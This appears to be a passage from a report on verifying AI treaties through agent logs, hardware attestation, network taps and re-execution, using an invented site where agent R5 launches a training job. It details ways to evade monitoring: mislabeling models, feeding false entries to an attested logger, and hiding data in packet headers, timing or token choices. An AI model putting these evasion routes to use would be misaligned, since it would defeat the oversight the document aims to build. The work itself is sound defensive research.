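Crosby and Wallach show how to save space by safely deleting less important log entries. The programs that write the log mark certain entries as important, and each hash in the tree records whether any entry below it is marked. The keeper can then delete an unmarked branch, keep only its top hash, and prove that the branch contained no marked entries. At the invented site, every entry that records a job launch could be marked.

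Sharif instead lets companies erase records, mainly so they can comply with privacy law. A "tombstone" replaces each erased record and keeps its number, its original hash and the reason for the deletion, so the rest of the chain can still be checked. If the developer replaced the entry for job 60518 with a tombstone, the chain would still pass, but the evidence would be gone. A verifier applying Rule A should therefore count that job's 3,072 accelerator-hours as unexplained.

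Records may also be kept for longer than their cryptography stays secure. In a Linux Foundation announcement (2026), the Technology Innovation Institute argued that such records need protection against future quantum computers for as long as anyone keeps them. If the signature scheme were broken, a forger could produce entries that look old. State A could still check them against the root it stored in 2027, as long as the hash function was still secure, but it could no longer prove to others that the root came from the developer.

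### Log formats for agents

Current formats for agent logs serve companies that expect questions from regulators, courts, insurers or customers, and none was designed for rival states. Some of the demand comes from Article 12 of the EU AI Act, which requires high-risk AI systems to allow events to be recorded automatically over their lifetime. According to Zhang, Article 19 requires the logs to be kept for at least six months. Emirdag's examples of high-risk systems are credit scoring and the pricing of life and health insurance. An agent that writes training code inside its developer's own data center resembles neither. Bindschaedler and colleagues note that Article 12 does not prescribe cryptographic tamper-evidence.

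The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops standards for the internet, hosts several drafts on agent logs. Individuals can submit such drafts, which expire after six months and carry no official approval. Emirdag's April 2026 version expired on 15 October, while Sharif's latest dates from August. Outside the IETF, the cloud security company OPAQUE developed a specification with AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute, and the Linux Foundation took it over in August. Its project page, *TRACE v0.1* (2026), describes it as a preview for developers. The formats differ in what they record and how they identify the model, which is essential for Rule B:

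| Format | What one record covers | Model | Protection against edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emirdag | A payment, a contract, access to regulated data or a similar action | Name and version | Hash chain for each agent; receipts from an independent custodian |
| Sharif | One event in an agent's session, such as a tool call or delegation | Name, optional | Hash chain for each session; optional signatures |
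| *TRACE v0.1* | One agent's work, with its tool calls reduced to a single hash and a count | Name, version and hash of the weights | Signature backed by hardware; public Merkle log |
| Bindschaedler and colleagues | One action, from the proposed call to its effects | Not separately; hashes of the agent's program and tools | Hash chain, Merkle trees and roots on a blockchain |

R5's call to launch_job would probably fall outside Emirdag's default categories, because a training job on the developer's own chips moves no money, forms no contract and commits nothing to an outside system. Companies can add categories, so this would be easy to fix. Keeping a separate chain for each agent is a more serious weakness, because if the developer withheld one agent's entire chain, the other chains would show no gap. Sharif's chains, one for each session, have the same problem. A treaty log would at least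 need a single tree that covers every agent at the site.

Sharif also distinguishes between agents that log their own actions and agents whose actions pass through a separate gateway that logs them. He considers the gateway more reliable because it has no incentive to leave anything out. This makes sense when a company is worried about its own agents, but a company under suspicion has the same incentive to omit records whether its agent or its gateway writes them. His rule that some records must exist before the action is more useful in that case. If a witness holds a record of job 60518's purpose before the job starts, the developer cannot choose a purpose after seeing what the job produced.

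TRACE is the only format in the table that would expose a developer running R5 under an older model's name, because R5's weights have a different hash. This works only if the hardware evidence behind the record is sound. The record would contain only a hash and a count of the tool calls, so an auditor would need the full transcript to learn that R5 had launched a job.

Proposals differ on whether to record an agent's reasoning. *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) includes reasoning traces along with messages, tool calls and system events. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave reasoning out because its form varies between models, it may reveal intellectual property, and some providers may forbid logging it. A commercial auditor can often do without the reasoning. Under Rule B, it might be the best available evidence of why R5 launched the job, but the developer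 would probably resist sharing it for the reasons Bindschaedler and colleagues give.

IETF's *AGTP-LOG* (2026) may be the draft closest to what states would need. It applies the Certificate Transparency tree to agent records, and by default each platform has its own log. The draft leaves the witnesses' role to be defined in a later revision, although witnesses would matter more to rival states than any other part.

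The overhead of tamper-evidence itself appears manageable. Bindschaedler and colleagues ran tests with simulated agent activity on a single computer with an Apple chip. The full system took a median of 47.6 microseconds and 512 bytes per event, compared with 20.3 microseconds and 272 bytes for plain logging. Sealing a batch of 100 events took about 30 milliseconds, mostly to prepare a blockchain transaction. Including sealing, the system could handle about 2,900 events a second, around three times what the invented site needs. Zhang's system handled about 400 actions a second, so the site would have to run several copies.

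For a treaty, the blockchain is the least useful part of Bindschaedler and colleagues' design. They publish roots there so that organizations without an agreed intermediary can check each other's records. At their projected price of $2.30 per 100,000 events, this would cost the site about $1,850 a day. They concede that an ordinary transparency log may be cheaper and simpler for parties who choose an auditor in advance. States A to E would have chosen one when they signed the agreement.

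## Hardware attestation as proof of where a record came from

The log entry for R5's job is signed with site logging key 4. If the developer keeps that key in an ordinary file, the developer can also use it to sign entries from other machines, such as a small office cluster. Hardware attestation would prevent this by tying the key to a particular chip and program. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines hardware attestation as cryptographically signed evidence from hardware components about their identity, configuration and operating state.

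### One attestation, step by step

*RFC 9334*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, sets out a general design for attestation. The IETF published it as an informational document, not a standard. The attester is the device that produces evidence about itself, the verifier appraises that evidence, and the relying party acts on the result. A bank, for example, could let another firm appraise a device before accepting a transaction from it. A state checking a rival would want to be both verifier and relying party, so that it did not have to trust anyone else's appraisal.

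Suppose the logging program at the invented site runs on one server, and state A wants to know whether it is the program both sides agreed on.

1. In the factory, the server's chip gets a private key that is supposed never to leave it.
2. When the server starts, code in read-only memory hashes the bootloader, a small program that starts the rest, before running it. The bootloader then hashes the core of the operating system (the kernel), and the kernel hashes the logging program. This is measured boot.
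3. State A sends a nonce, a random number that nobody could have predicted.
4. The chip signs a report containing the nonce and the hashes.
5. State A checks the manufacturer's endorsement, a certificate for the chip's public key. It vouches that the private half exists only inside a genuine chip.
6. State A compares the hashes with reference values, which are the hashes the agreed software should give, and accepts or rejects the server.

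Chips commonly fold the hashes from step 2 into one running value. If H is the hash function and M₀ is zero, then

M₁ = H(M₀, bootloader), M₂ = H(M₁, kernel), M₃ = H(M₂, logging program).

Software can add to this value but cannot restore an earlier one. The bootloader records a tampered kernel before the kernel runs, and the kernel cannot remove that record.

Measured boot records whatever software starts, whether or not it is approved. Secure boot, a related feature, blocks software that lacks an approved signature. Baker and colleagues note that the chip's vendor normally holds the power to approve software, and that an agreement might be able to transfer it to the verifier.

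The nonce stops the developer from replaying an old report, but it shows only that the signature is recent. Birkholz and colleagues warn that the values in a report may be much older than its signature. If a server started in February, its March report will contain hashes recorded in February, signed together with a new nonce.

### Tying the logging key to a program

After measured boot, an administrator could still read key 4 from the server's memory. Confidential computing prevents this by using chip features to encrypt a program's memory so that the machine's operator cannot read it. The protected area is called a trusted execution environment, or enclave. TRACE, one of the agent-log formats, uses AMD's version, which protects a whole virtual machine, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Linux Foundation Introduces TRACE Standard for AI Runtime Evidence* (2026). Nvidia has built such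 features into its AI chips, and Baker and colleagues list Huawei, Google and Graphcore among the companies that have built or announced versions. The UK AI Security Institute used some of these features in a pilot with Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined to run safety tests on a model confidentially.

The logging program can create key 4 inside the enclave after it starts and have the chip include a hash of the public half in its next report. State A then has one signed statement that covers both the program and the key. As long as the agreed program has no function for exporting the private half, only that program on that chip can sign with key 4. State A can check all 80 million entries a day by ordinary signature verification, without asking for another report. After a restart or an update, the program would create a new key and need a new report.

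Models are harder to attest than logging programs because they are much larger. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), an account of a May meeting held by the research organizations FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety, describes current confidential computing as typically impractical for frontier models with several terabytes of weights. A developer might therefore be able to attest its logging program years before it can attest the servers running R5.

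### What a valid report establishes

If the hardware is sound, a valid report shows that a genuine chip loaded software with the listed hashes and signed the report after state A sent the nonce.

The report does not show that the software is harmless, because a hash identifies a program without describing what it does. To check that, state A's experts would have to read the source code, build the program themselves and confirm that they get the same hash. The hash will match even if they overlook a backdoor.

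An attestation report covers only one chip. A developer with 100,000 accelerators could attest 80,000 of them and use the other 20,000 for anything, and every report would still be valid. Baker and colleagues also consider a cluster in which altered chips pass unlogged instructions to unaltered ones, and suggest that each chip require a signed certificate from its neighbors before working with them.

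The chip's location is also uncertain, because a manufacturer endorses every genuine chip it sells, wherever the chip ends up. Birkholz and colleagues give the example of a company that wants to admit only its own laptops to its network, not every healthy laptop from the same maker, and so needs a list of its own devices' keys. For the invented site, a list of 100,000 32-byte keys would take up only 3.2 megabytes, but inspectors would have to collect the keys on site and then make sure the chips stayed there.

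The time in a log entry may also be wrong, because many enclaves have no trustworthy clock of their own. The time on R5's entry, 14:22:09, may come from a machine that the developer controls. State A could narrow down the time by sending the logging program a nonce at 14:00 to include in later entries. If the witnesses receive a checkpoint covering R5's entry at 15:00, the program must have written the entry within that hour, and an hour's uncertainty makes little difference to a 14-day rule.

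### An attested logger fed false labels

Suppose state A has read the logging program's code, the hashes match, and key 4 exists only inside the enclave. The harness that runs the agents is on an ordinary server. When R5 launches its job, the harness sends the logging program an entry that lists the model as R4, an older model, and the purpose as safety research. The logging program adds the entry to the chain and signs it. Every check passes, even though the entry hides a breach of Rule B.

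Attestation would reveal whether someone had altered the code of aider, the harness from the *Hearsay* experiments, to falsify the record, because the altered copy's hash would differ from the released version's. It would not have helped with SWE-agent, which dropped tool calls from its record even when run exactly as released.

The remedy is to attest the components that know the facts, so that fewer fields depend on the developer's word. For R5's entry, this could work as follows:

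| Field | Component that could supply it | Remaining difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Server that loads the weights and hashes them | Enclaves too small for the largest models |
| Prompt and tool call | Harness | The agreed harness may itself leave things out |
| 512 accelerators for 6 hours | Job scheduler, backed by reports from the chips | Chips that send no report |
| Declared purpose | None | The developer or its agent chooses the label |

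With the first row in place, the developer could no longer pass R5 off as R4. No component can measure a job's purpose, so attestation can establish only who declared that purpose and roughly when.

Even if TRACE were generally adopted, it could prove what AI agents did only for actions that attested components observe directly. Vendors sometimes promise more. OPAQUE's chief executive, Aaron Fulkerson, said that general adoption of TRACE would make it possible to prove what agents "actually did".

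### Four premises and the objections to them

Using attestation to verify a treaty depends on four assumptions: the chip's key is secret, the manufacturer is honest, the chip matches its design, and the measured code is the code that runs. If all four hold, a valid report proves that the agreed program signed the log. Companies that rent cloud computers routinely accept these assumptions, but a rival state has reason to doubt each of them, and the report may not reveal that one is false.

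Threats to the key's secrecy start in the factory. If the manufacturer creates the key on another machine and copies it onto the chip, anyone who keeps a second copy can sign as that chip. Creating the key inside the chip is safer, though someone might still trick the manufacturer into endorsing a key that belongs to no chip. After delivery, the main threat is the owner, who under a treaty is also the suspect and can practice attacks on identical chips for years. Researchers with physical access have defeated commercial secure enclaves. Attackers may not need physical access, since *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a processor flaw that made it possible to forge attestations with software alone. A developer that extracted the logging server's key could produce valid reports on any computer. Guards, cameras and sealed enclosures would therefore have to protect the chip as well.

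State A relies on the manufacturer's endorsement to tell a real chip from a fake one, so the manufacturer has to be honest. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* points out that nothing in the protocol stops a manufacturer and a spy agency from issuing valid attestations together. They could not necessarily read what was running on genuine chips, but they could add a fake chip to a network, perhaps without anyone noticing. One fake chip would be enough to forge a treaty log. If an American site used Nvidia chips, China would depend on an American company to vouch for American compliance, and using Huawei chips instead would give the United States the same problem. State A could register each chip's key at installation and refuse any key the manufacturer endorsed later. This would keep out new fakes but would not reveal a weakness the manufacturer had built into the chips before delivery.

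A laboratory can look for such weaknesses by removing a chip's layers one by one, scanning each with an electron microscope and comparing the circuits with the published design. This destroys the chip, so inspectors can examine only a sample. If the manufacturer had altered 1% of the site's 100,000 chips, a random sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including an altered one. But a cheat needs to alter only the logging server's chip, and the same sample would have a 0.3% chance of including that chip.

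It would be better to choose that chip at random. Suppose the developer delivers 20 identical chips, and inspectors randomly draw one for the logging server and ten for the laboratory. If one of the 20 is altered, it has a 5% chance of going into service and a 50% chance of going to the laboratory. Altering more chips does not help the cheat, because it makes the laboratory more likely to receive one.

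These odds assume that the laboratory can recognize an altered chip. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* cites hardware trojans (hidden malicious changes to a chip) that researchers made by changing only the dopants, the impurities that control how silicon conducts electricity. Such trojans are nearly impossible to find even with an electron microscope because they leave the layout unchanged and add no circuits. Baker and colleagues are more hopeful, citing work suggesting that removing layers in selected places may reveal even analog trojans, though it is unclear whether that would include altered dopants. A chip can also match its design and still be unsafe because the design contains a backdoor. If state A distrusts the designer as well as the factory, it has to examine both the design and the chips.

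The fourth premise, that the measured code is the code that runs, is weakest at the bottom layer. Each layer measures the next, but nothing independent measures the first. Baker and colleagues note that malicious firmware (the chip's built-in software) could therefore hide its malicious properties when it measures itself. Inspectors might have to scan the part of the chip that stores the firmware. The developer could also run the agreed software to answer a challenge and load different software afterwards. Two possible countermeasures are challenges at unpredictable times with very short deadlines, and a counter in the chip that advances whenever the chip runs without approved firmware.

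An attacker who exploits a bug in running software can take control without changing the hashes recorded at startup. Smaller programs have fewer places for such bugs. The Linux operating system has millions of lines of code, and researchers found over 1,000 vulnerabilities in it within a few years. Some hypervisors, programs that isolate virtual machines, have only tens of thousands of lines. A logging system could be small enough for engineers to prove mathematically that its code meets its specification.

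The argument needs all four premises, so moderate doubts about each add up. If state A gave each premise a 90% chance of being true and treated them as independent, it could be only about 66% confident that all four were true.

### Whether rivals could trust the same chip

One approach is to extend and harden the features that chips already have. Aarne (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, observes that processors, AI chips and network chips can already prove to outsiders that they are genuine and have the latest security updates. He proposes combining these features into one system for a whole data center, with tamper-evident cameras that outsiders can view and verifiable controls on who enters. He argues that customers and regulators want such proof anyway, so companies have a commercial reason to build the system. It still needs research, as well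 as precise standards that a treaty could refer to.

Baker and colleagues describe hardened AI chips that could give a verifier a signed certificate for each workload, stating which code and data had produced a model, or which model had produced an output. The developer would declare where in memory the weights and data were, and the system software would check the declaration. This would give a more direct view of a computation than any other method, because the alternatives can only infer a chip's activity from outside. But Baker and colleagues call the security problems severe and unsolved, and they treat these features as one of six possible layers of verification.

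Rivals might come to trust one design by examining it together. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), part of a series by Aarne and James Petrie, proposes that governments share design documents and source code and defend each choice to the other side's experts. The governments would investigate anything suspicious and correct remaining flaws in the next generation of chips. A companion paper, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), also discusses designing a new chip jointly or combining redundant designs, and suggests that different components may need different approaches. Flashbots' *ZTEE2 Supply Chains* argues that a verifiable supply chain is within reach and that existing research already supplies pieces of it.

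This camp's best argument is that today's failures may reflect commercial priorities more than physical limits. Chipmakers have had reasons to favor speed and early release over security, and few invite leading outside researchers to attack their products. Governments that wanted a trustworthy chip could pay for a slower and simpler one.

Cankaya thinks the field should strongly deprioritize trying to build AI chips or general-purpose processors that two rival states can both trust. An attacker with a state's resources needs to hide only one weakness in a chip, so a defender would have to prove that it contains none. Some chips with hardened supply chains are used in air-defense networks, but by his account, making such chips trustworthy to even one country takes years and expensive infrastructure. He wants a system that states could deploy in weeks or months. He says nuclear arms-control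 researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

A shared chip would also be a single point of failure. Manufacturers usually cannot repair a hardware flaw in chips they have already sold, and Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing four million H100s would cost about $120 billion. Until the replacements arrived, both sides would have reason to doubt every report from the old chips. Cankaya instead proposes that each side rely on processors it made itself and cross-check the results.

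*Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) supports this objection with its finding that no single technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary. The threats include malicious circuit designs bought from other companies and one piece of silicon swapped for another inside the finished package. Cankaya and colleagues cite the finding to argue for a system without shared chips. Ilhan and colleagues instead propose combining several techniques, with the strictest checks for the most critical chips and neutral authorities to carry them out. Their goal is to make trust in hardware "measurable rather than assumed", even between geopolitical competitors.

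For an agreement between rivals in the next year or two, Cankaya's objection is stronger, because nobody has yet shown that the joint reviews and layered checks would satisfy a hostile state. *AViD Workshop 2026* concludes that attestations from inside an adversary's data center are probably insufficient on their own against attackers with a state's resources. Attestation is more useful within one country. In Lifland's disclosure scheme, the company and the auditor may both be willing to trust Nvidia, and if so, attestation would be good evidence that a log came from the declared machines.

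Rival states also have a middle option, because a logging chip does not have to be an AI chip. Harack proposes using narrow-purpose verification hardware in combination with a data center that both sides have verified, and estimated in 2025 that serious effort could make this possible within a few years. The invented site writes about 930 log entries a second, so a slow chip that only hashes and signs might be enough, and it would be much easier to inspect than an accelerator. The chip would still sign any false entry the developer's software sent it, so a verifier would need to collect evidence at a point in the data center where the developer could not falsify it first.

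## Where in the data center agent activity is recorded

When R5 launched job 60518, the launch left traces throughout the invented site, from the program running the agent down to the power cables. A verifier could ask for a record from any of these layers:

| Layer | Record of job 60518 | Who controls the recorder | What the record misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent software (the harness) | Prompt, R5's reasoning, the launch_job call, declared purpose, result | Developer | Whatever the software leaves out |
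| Tool gateway | The call, the permission and the reply | Developer | R5's reasoning; what the script does later |
| Inference server | R5's weights, the prompt and the reply | Developer | Whether anything acted on the reply |
| Job scheduler | Owner, script, 512 accelerators, start and end times | Developer | Jobs started without the scheduler |
| Host and chip firmware | 512 chips busy for six hours, their memory use and temperature | Developer, unless attestation works | Agent and purpose |
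| Network boundary | Hashes of the data that crossed certain cables | Verifier, with checks by the developer | Anything that stays inside |
| Power supply | Higher current for six hours | Verifier | Model, agent and purpose |

Records from the upper layers contain more information about what an agent is doing because only the developer's software at those layers handles the prompt and the project name. At the lower layers, a chip multiplies the same kinds of matrices for safety research as for capabilities research. Recorders at the lower layers are easier to make independent of the developer, however, because they can be simple. A verifier can build a device that measures current and let the developer inspect it, but the verifier could not supply its own harness without replacing software that the developer's researchers use every day.

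### From the harness to the power cable

The harness can keep the fullest record because everything the model receives and produces passes through it. For R5, this includes the earlier results that led to the job. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenClaw and three similar personal assistants, not research agents. In all four, the code that restricts access to files has the same privileges as the code that processes incoming text. An attacker who took over such a program with a malicious message might therefore also be able to alter its log. Under a treaty, the bigger worry is that the developer can rewrite the harness at any time.

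A tool gateway, the separate program that tool calls pass through, can also refuse calls that break a policy. Its log is no better protected from the developer than the harness's. The log also doesn't record what the job does after it starts, because train.py can read another dataset or start another process without a tool call.

The inference server loads the weights and turns prompts into replies, so it is the natural place to check which model an agent used. Cankaya lists what it must log for someone to recompute a reply exactly: the type of chip, the exact weights, how the server divided the model among chips, the software versions, and the batch size (how many requests the chips processed together). Only the batch size changes from moment to moment, so the running log needs just one extra number per step. The server's log cannot show what happened after a reply, so R5's request for 512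 accelerators looks the same there whether the harness carried it out or discarded it.

For Rule A, the scheduler's record is the most useful because it directly gives the number of accelerators and the hours. But the scheduler does not verify the job's description, and an administrator may be able to start work on a machine without using the scheduler. Cankaya notes in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that scheduler traffic uses the same network as training scripts and prompts. A device on that network could therefore capture the scheduler's instructions without relying on the scheduler's log.

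Below the scheduler, the operating system and chip firmware report each chip's workload, memory use, clock speed and temperature. These readings can reveal the type of work. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) reports that Rahman and Tajdari used them to identify training with 98% accuracy across nine types of AI chip. Detection fell to 43% against one disguise that their classifier had not learned. The developer could also falsify the readings, because it controls the software that reports them.

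A verifier could check more directly whether a machine holds particular data in memory by requesting part of it and timing the response. Local memory responds in about 100 nanoseconds, while fetching the data from another server takes one or two microseconds. Cankaya considers this check optional because the timing device has to be close to the memory. He knows of no demonstration that such a device can distinguish one server's memory from another's.

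The power supply is the easiest layer to monitor without the developer's help. Kimpson detected hidden training with a current probe on a single chip. Sensor placement matters because a meter for the whole building would barely register job 60518, which used about 0.5% of the site's chips.

Network traffic has some of the advantages of both ends, because prompts, replies and tool calls are still readable in it and the verifier can supply the recorder. The verifier can also check the developer's own logs against the recorded traffic. For example, the developer might change the harness entry for job 60518 to list R4 instead of R5. If the verifier already holds a hash of the traffic between the harness and the inference server, the developer cannot alter the record of that traffic to match without being detected.

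### Why boundary traffic comes first

Cankaya distinguishes three networks in an AI data center. The frontend network connects the machines to the outside and carries prompts, replies, scripts and staff logins. The storage network carries datasets and checkpoints, which are saved copies of a model. The compute network links the chips and carries intermediate results of calculations, such as the gradients used to adjust a model's weights during training.

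He would put taps on the frontend network first, partly because it carries so much less data. A unit of 256 chips serving a language model at full capacity might produce 385,000 tokens a second. Each takes up about 250 bytes, most of it packaging, which gives

385,000 × 250 × 8 ≈ 0.77 gigabits a second.

The links that connect the same unit to others for training can carry 204,800 gigabits a second, about 266,000 times as much. That is too much data to store in full for a later audit.

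Frontend traffic also tolerates delay. A language model takes 10 to 100 milliseconds to produce each token, so users would hardly notice a few more milliseconds at the boundary. The same delay between chips in training would slow the whole run, because the chips wait for each other's results. Frontend traffic is also easier to interpret than gradients, which mean little until someone matches them to a job, a training step and a part of the model.

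Some links between chips are also hard to tap. Light in an optical fiber can be split without electronics, but many links inside a rack are copper. A copper tap has to read the signal electronically, which would require modified hardware and the manufacturer's help. Taps placed only between groups of chips would miss a job that stayed inside one group, and Google's largest groups contain more than 9,000 chips.

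The argument for starting at the boundary is that secret work is of little use unless instructions can get in and results can get out. Cankaya would next add taps on the storage network to record which datasets and models the machines load. He would only sample the compute network. Splitters on every optical link would lead to a switch that connects one randomly chosen link at a time to a recorder, so the developer could not predict which data it would have to explain.

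### Where to draw the perimeter

The boundary can also be inside the site. At the invented site, R5 and job 60518 both run inside, so a tap on the outside cables would miss the tool call, the script and the training. It would record something only when results left the building.

Cankaya also describes smaller perimeters. For inference, a perimeter could enclose a pod of a few hundred accelerators, with taps on every frontend link in or out. R5's prompts and replies would cross a tap at every step, as long as the harness ran outside the pod. An agreement would have to require the harness to stay outside, because otherwise the developer could move it inside and the conversation would never reach a tap.

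Training needs a larger perimeter. Job 60518 would fill two of the 256-chip units, which would exchange gradients throughout the six hours, so the perimeter would have to enclose both units or the verifier would have to sample the links between them. The two sides would negotiate the perimeter's size.

### Inside the Secure Gateway Device

Cankaya and colleagues propose placing a "Secure Gateway Device" at the perimeter to give the verifier hashes of everything that crosses it. The device must also stop the developer from hiding messages in the traffic and the verifier from extracting secrets. It intercepts each packet, cleans it and sends it on, whereas an ordinary tap only copies traffic.

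Traffic from outside usually arrives encrypted, and one of the developer's servers decrypts it. The device sits just behind that server, so it hashes readable data. If the site also encrypts its internal traffic, the device hashes the encrypted version, and the developer keeps the keys needed to decrypt that traffic in a later audit.

Every packet has a header with delivery information, and the sender can freely choose some of its fields. For example, the computer that opens a connection picks a port number. If port 5000 means 0 and port 5001 means 1, each connection carries a hidden bit. At 1,000 connections a second, that adds up to about 10 megabytes a day. A component called an active warden therefore overwrites all such fields. It keeps a table of the old and new values so that replies still reach the right program.

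The new values must be unpredictable, because attackers can hijack connections whose numbers they can guess. But if one side chose the values, it could hide messages in them. The device therefore uses numbers that both sides generate together:

1. Each side's own generator picks a random number and commits to it.
2. Once both have committed, both reveal their numbers.
3. The device compares the two numbers bit by bit, writing 1 where they differ and 0 where they match.

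If the developer's number is 1011 and the verifier's is 0110, the result is 1101. Neither side can control the result, because each fixed its own number before learning the other's. The generators prepare long lists of these values in advance, and the warden uses them in order. Both sides watch the warden's output and can check that it used the right value each time.

The timing of packets can also carry a message, so the device holds packets and releases them on a fixed schedule. The number of packets in each release can still carry information. If a 100-gigabit link releases packets every 10 milliseconds, up to 625,000 small packets fit in each interval, so the number sent could encode about 19 bits. The order of packets from different connections could encode far more. Cankaya and colleagues therefore propose fixing both the order and the number of packets each connection sends per interval.

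A processor that the verifier trusts hashes the contents of the packets, without their headers, in groups. A packet holding a single token has only about 200,000 possible contents, so if it were hashed alone, the verifier could guess the contents from the hash unless the packet also contained something unpredictable. Cankaya and colleagues suggest putting at least ten tokens in each packet or computing one hash for every 100 packets. The device sends no timestamps, since their last digits could hide data, so each side records when a hash arrives.

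The developer might suspect the verifier's processor of sending more than hashes. An optical splitter on the outgoing fiber gives the developer a copy of everything the verifier receives. The developer has kept the original traffic, so it can recompute each hash and compare it with the copy.

A processor could still send hidden information through the timing or wavelength of its light. To prevent this, a second device, controlled by the developer, converts the light into an electrical signal and back, then sends the hashes on its own schedule. Because the developer could use this device to alter the hashes, another splitter returns a copy of the final signal to the verifier's processor.

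With this arrangement, the two sides do not need a chip they both trust, but both must trust the splitters. The simplest kind of splitter is two strands of glass fused together. It has no circuits that could hide a trojan, and inspectors can examine it under a microscope. Cankaya suggests making optical parts easy to swap out so that either side can send one to a laboratory at short notice.

### The manifest

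The verifier has a long list of hashes that reveal neither the data nor its type. The developer therefore writes a manifest listing which workloads the hashes belong to. Cankaya proposes two versions. An optional public version gives the verifier broad labels, for example that one range of hashes covers a reply to a prompt and the next covers a file download. The private version holds the details needed to check those labels, such as the tokens.

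The developer has to track exactly what each hash covers. In an example from Cankaya and colleagues, each hash covers 150 packets and each packet carries one token. If one reply has 120 tokens and the next has 70, one hash covers the whole first reply and the first 30 tokens of the second. To account for that hash, the developer must produce data from both replies. If R5's reply shared a hash with a customer's, checking R5 would mean submitting part of the customer's reply too.

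For job 60518, the manifest might list a range of hashes as R5's reply to agent run 7731. The verifier can challenge any hash in the range, and the developer must then supply the data to an auditing environment, an isolated system that reports only an agreed verdict. The developer fails the challenge if the data are missing or give a different hash. If the data match, the auditing environment recomputes the reply from the declared model. This check should reveal whether the developer had falsely attributed the reply to R4.

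The public labels help the verifier choose what to challenge, such as job launches. But if it challenged only hashes labeled as job launches, the developer could avoid scrutiny by labeling a launch as a file download. The verifier should therefore draw at least some challenges at random from all the hashes.

### What the building has to guarantee

All of this assumes that the tapped cables are the only way to communicate with the machines inside. A hidden radio or an extra fiber would defeat the design however well the hashing worked, so Cankaya makes physical security a precondition. Guards or cameras would continuously monitor:

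- who enters and leaves, and which devices they touch;
- the cables of the taps and sensors;
- the outside of the building;
- radio and sound from the servers, using verifier-installed sensors that can send only an alarm.

Inspectors would check random samples of the optical parts, the sensors and any tamper-evident seals. They would also check who made each device.

The goal is to keep hidden channels below kilobits a second, which Cankaya considers much more achievable than eliminating them. Cankaya and colleagues argue that the results of practically all meaningful computation are far too large for very slow channels. In one laboratory example of a hidden channel, researchers made a computer's memory emit radio signals that carried about 1,000 bits a second over three meters.

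This is convincing for model weights but less so for research. At 1,000 bits a second, smuggling out a one-terabyte model would take about 250 years, but a 5,000-byte description of a better training method would take 40 seconds. Research agents produce short, valuable results like this. Cankaya and colleagues leave secret work that needs very little outgoing bandwidth for future study. They also place no limit on hidden incoming messages, which could carry the instructions for such work.

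The permitted traffic itself contains a much faster channel. A model often has several acceptable next words, and a developer could encode data in the choice among them. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that, in the worst case, a cluster of 200,000 chips could leak about 40 megabits a second this way even with checks by re-execution, enough to leak a one-terabyte model in under three days. Closing this channel depends on recomputing replies exactly, which no gateway can do by itself.

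### What exists so far

The Secure Gateway Device exists only as a design. Stock exchanges already use network taps to record trading, and optical splitters are ordinary commercial parts. The active warden is less mature. The most advanced one Cankaya knows of is a reprogrammed network switch that researchers at Rice University built for settings where everyone trusts its operator. He would prefer a warden that uses fixed circuits on an FPGA, a chip whose wiring engineers can configure after manufacture, but nobody has made one yet.

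*Network Traffic Hashing*, by the hardware engineering firm Amodo, reports tests of hashing at full speed on a 400-gigabit link. An ordinary server with a 32-core processor kept up when packets were 1,500 bytes or larger, but fell behind when they were 512 bytes or smaller. Streamed replies with one token per packet would use packets that small, although boundary links may seldom be full. A specialized Nvidia network processor reached only about 162 gigabits a second. Amodo considers a server on every link impractical for systems with more than 10,000 links and plans to try an FPGA next.

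The result does not carry over directly to the Secure Gateway Device. The algorithms that kept up with 1,500-byte packets need a secret key. In Cankaya's design the developer has to recompute the hashes, so it would need the key too, and these algorithms are not designed to stop someone with the key from finding other data with the same hash. BLAKE3, the only algorithm in the live test that works without a key, kept up only with 9,000-byte packets. An FPGA may solve this. Cankaya estimates from published designs that a mid-range FPGA could run SHA-3, which also needs no key, at about 410 gigabits a second using 13% of its circuits.

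Engineers do not yet know whether the fastest optical links can spare enough light for a splitter. Cankaya also leaves open how to install and power the taps securely, and which alarm channel would be safe to use when the two sides' processors disagree.

It is also unclear whether the device would work for research agents' traffic. Cankaya and colleagues designed it for replies to outside customers, which follow a regular format, but research agents also move files, log in to machines and start jobs. Cankaya asks how feasible it would be to require that all outgoing traffic be explainable from incoming traffic, since much frontend traffic is unrelated to running or training models.

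Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes two test projects that are under way. One is Amodo's own pilot, which combines network taps with recomputation on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. The other is a test bed at Lucid Computing, a startup that has fitted monitoring equipment to racks of H100 servers inside a research cluster. A government-funded red team tries to defeat the equipment, controls the test plan, and publishes the results, including failures.

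## Checking that a recorded computation really ran

A record is accurate if the logged model, inputs and code produced the logged output. A matching hash from a tap doesn't establish this, because the hash covers only the text of the reply. If the developer's manifest attributed R5's reply to R4, the hash would still match. Cankaya separates accuracy from compliance, which is whether the rules allowed the computation. For example, the record of R5's launch of job 60518 could pass a perfect accuracy check even if the launch broke Rule B.

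The basic check has four steps:

1. The developer commits to every record before it knows which ones the verifier will check.
2. The verifier draws some records at random.
3. A checking machine runs those computations again from the logged model, inputs and settings. This is re-execution, or replay.
4. The machine compares the new outputs with the recorded ones.

A mismatch may mean that the developer declared the wrong model or settings, but it may also mean that the equipment failed. Because a mismatch does not prove cheating, Cankaya would have both sides investigate.

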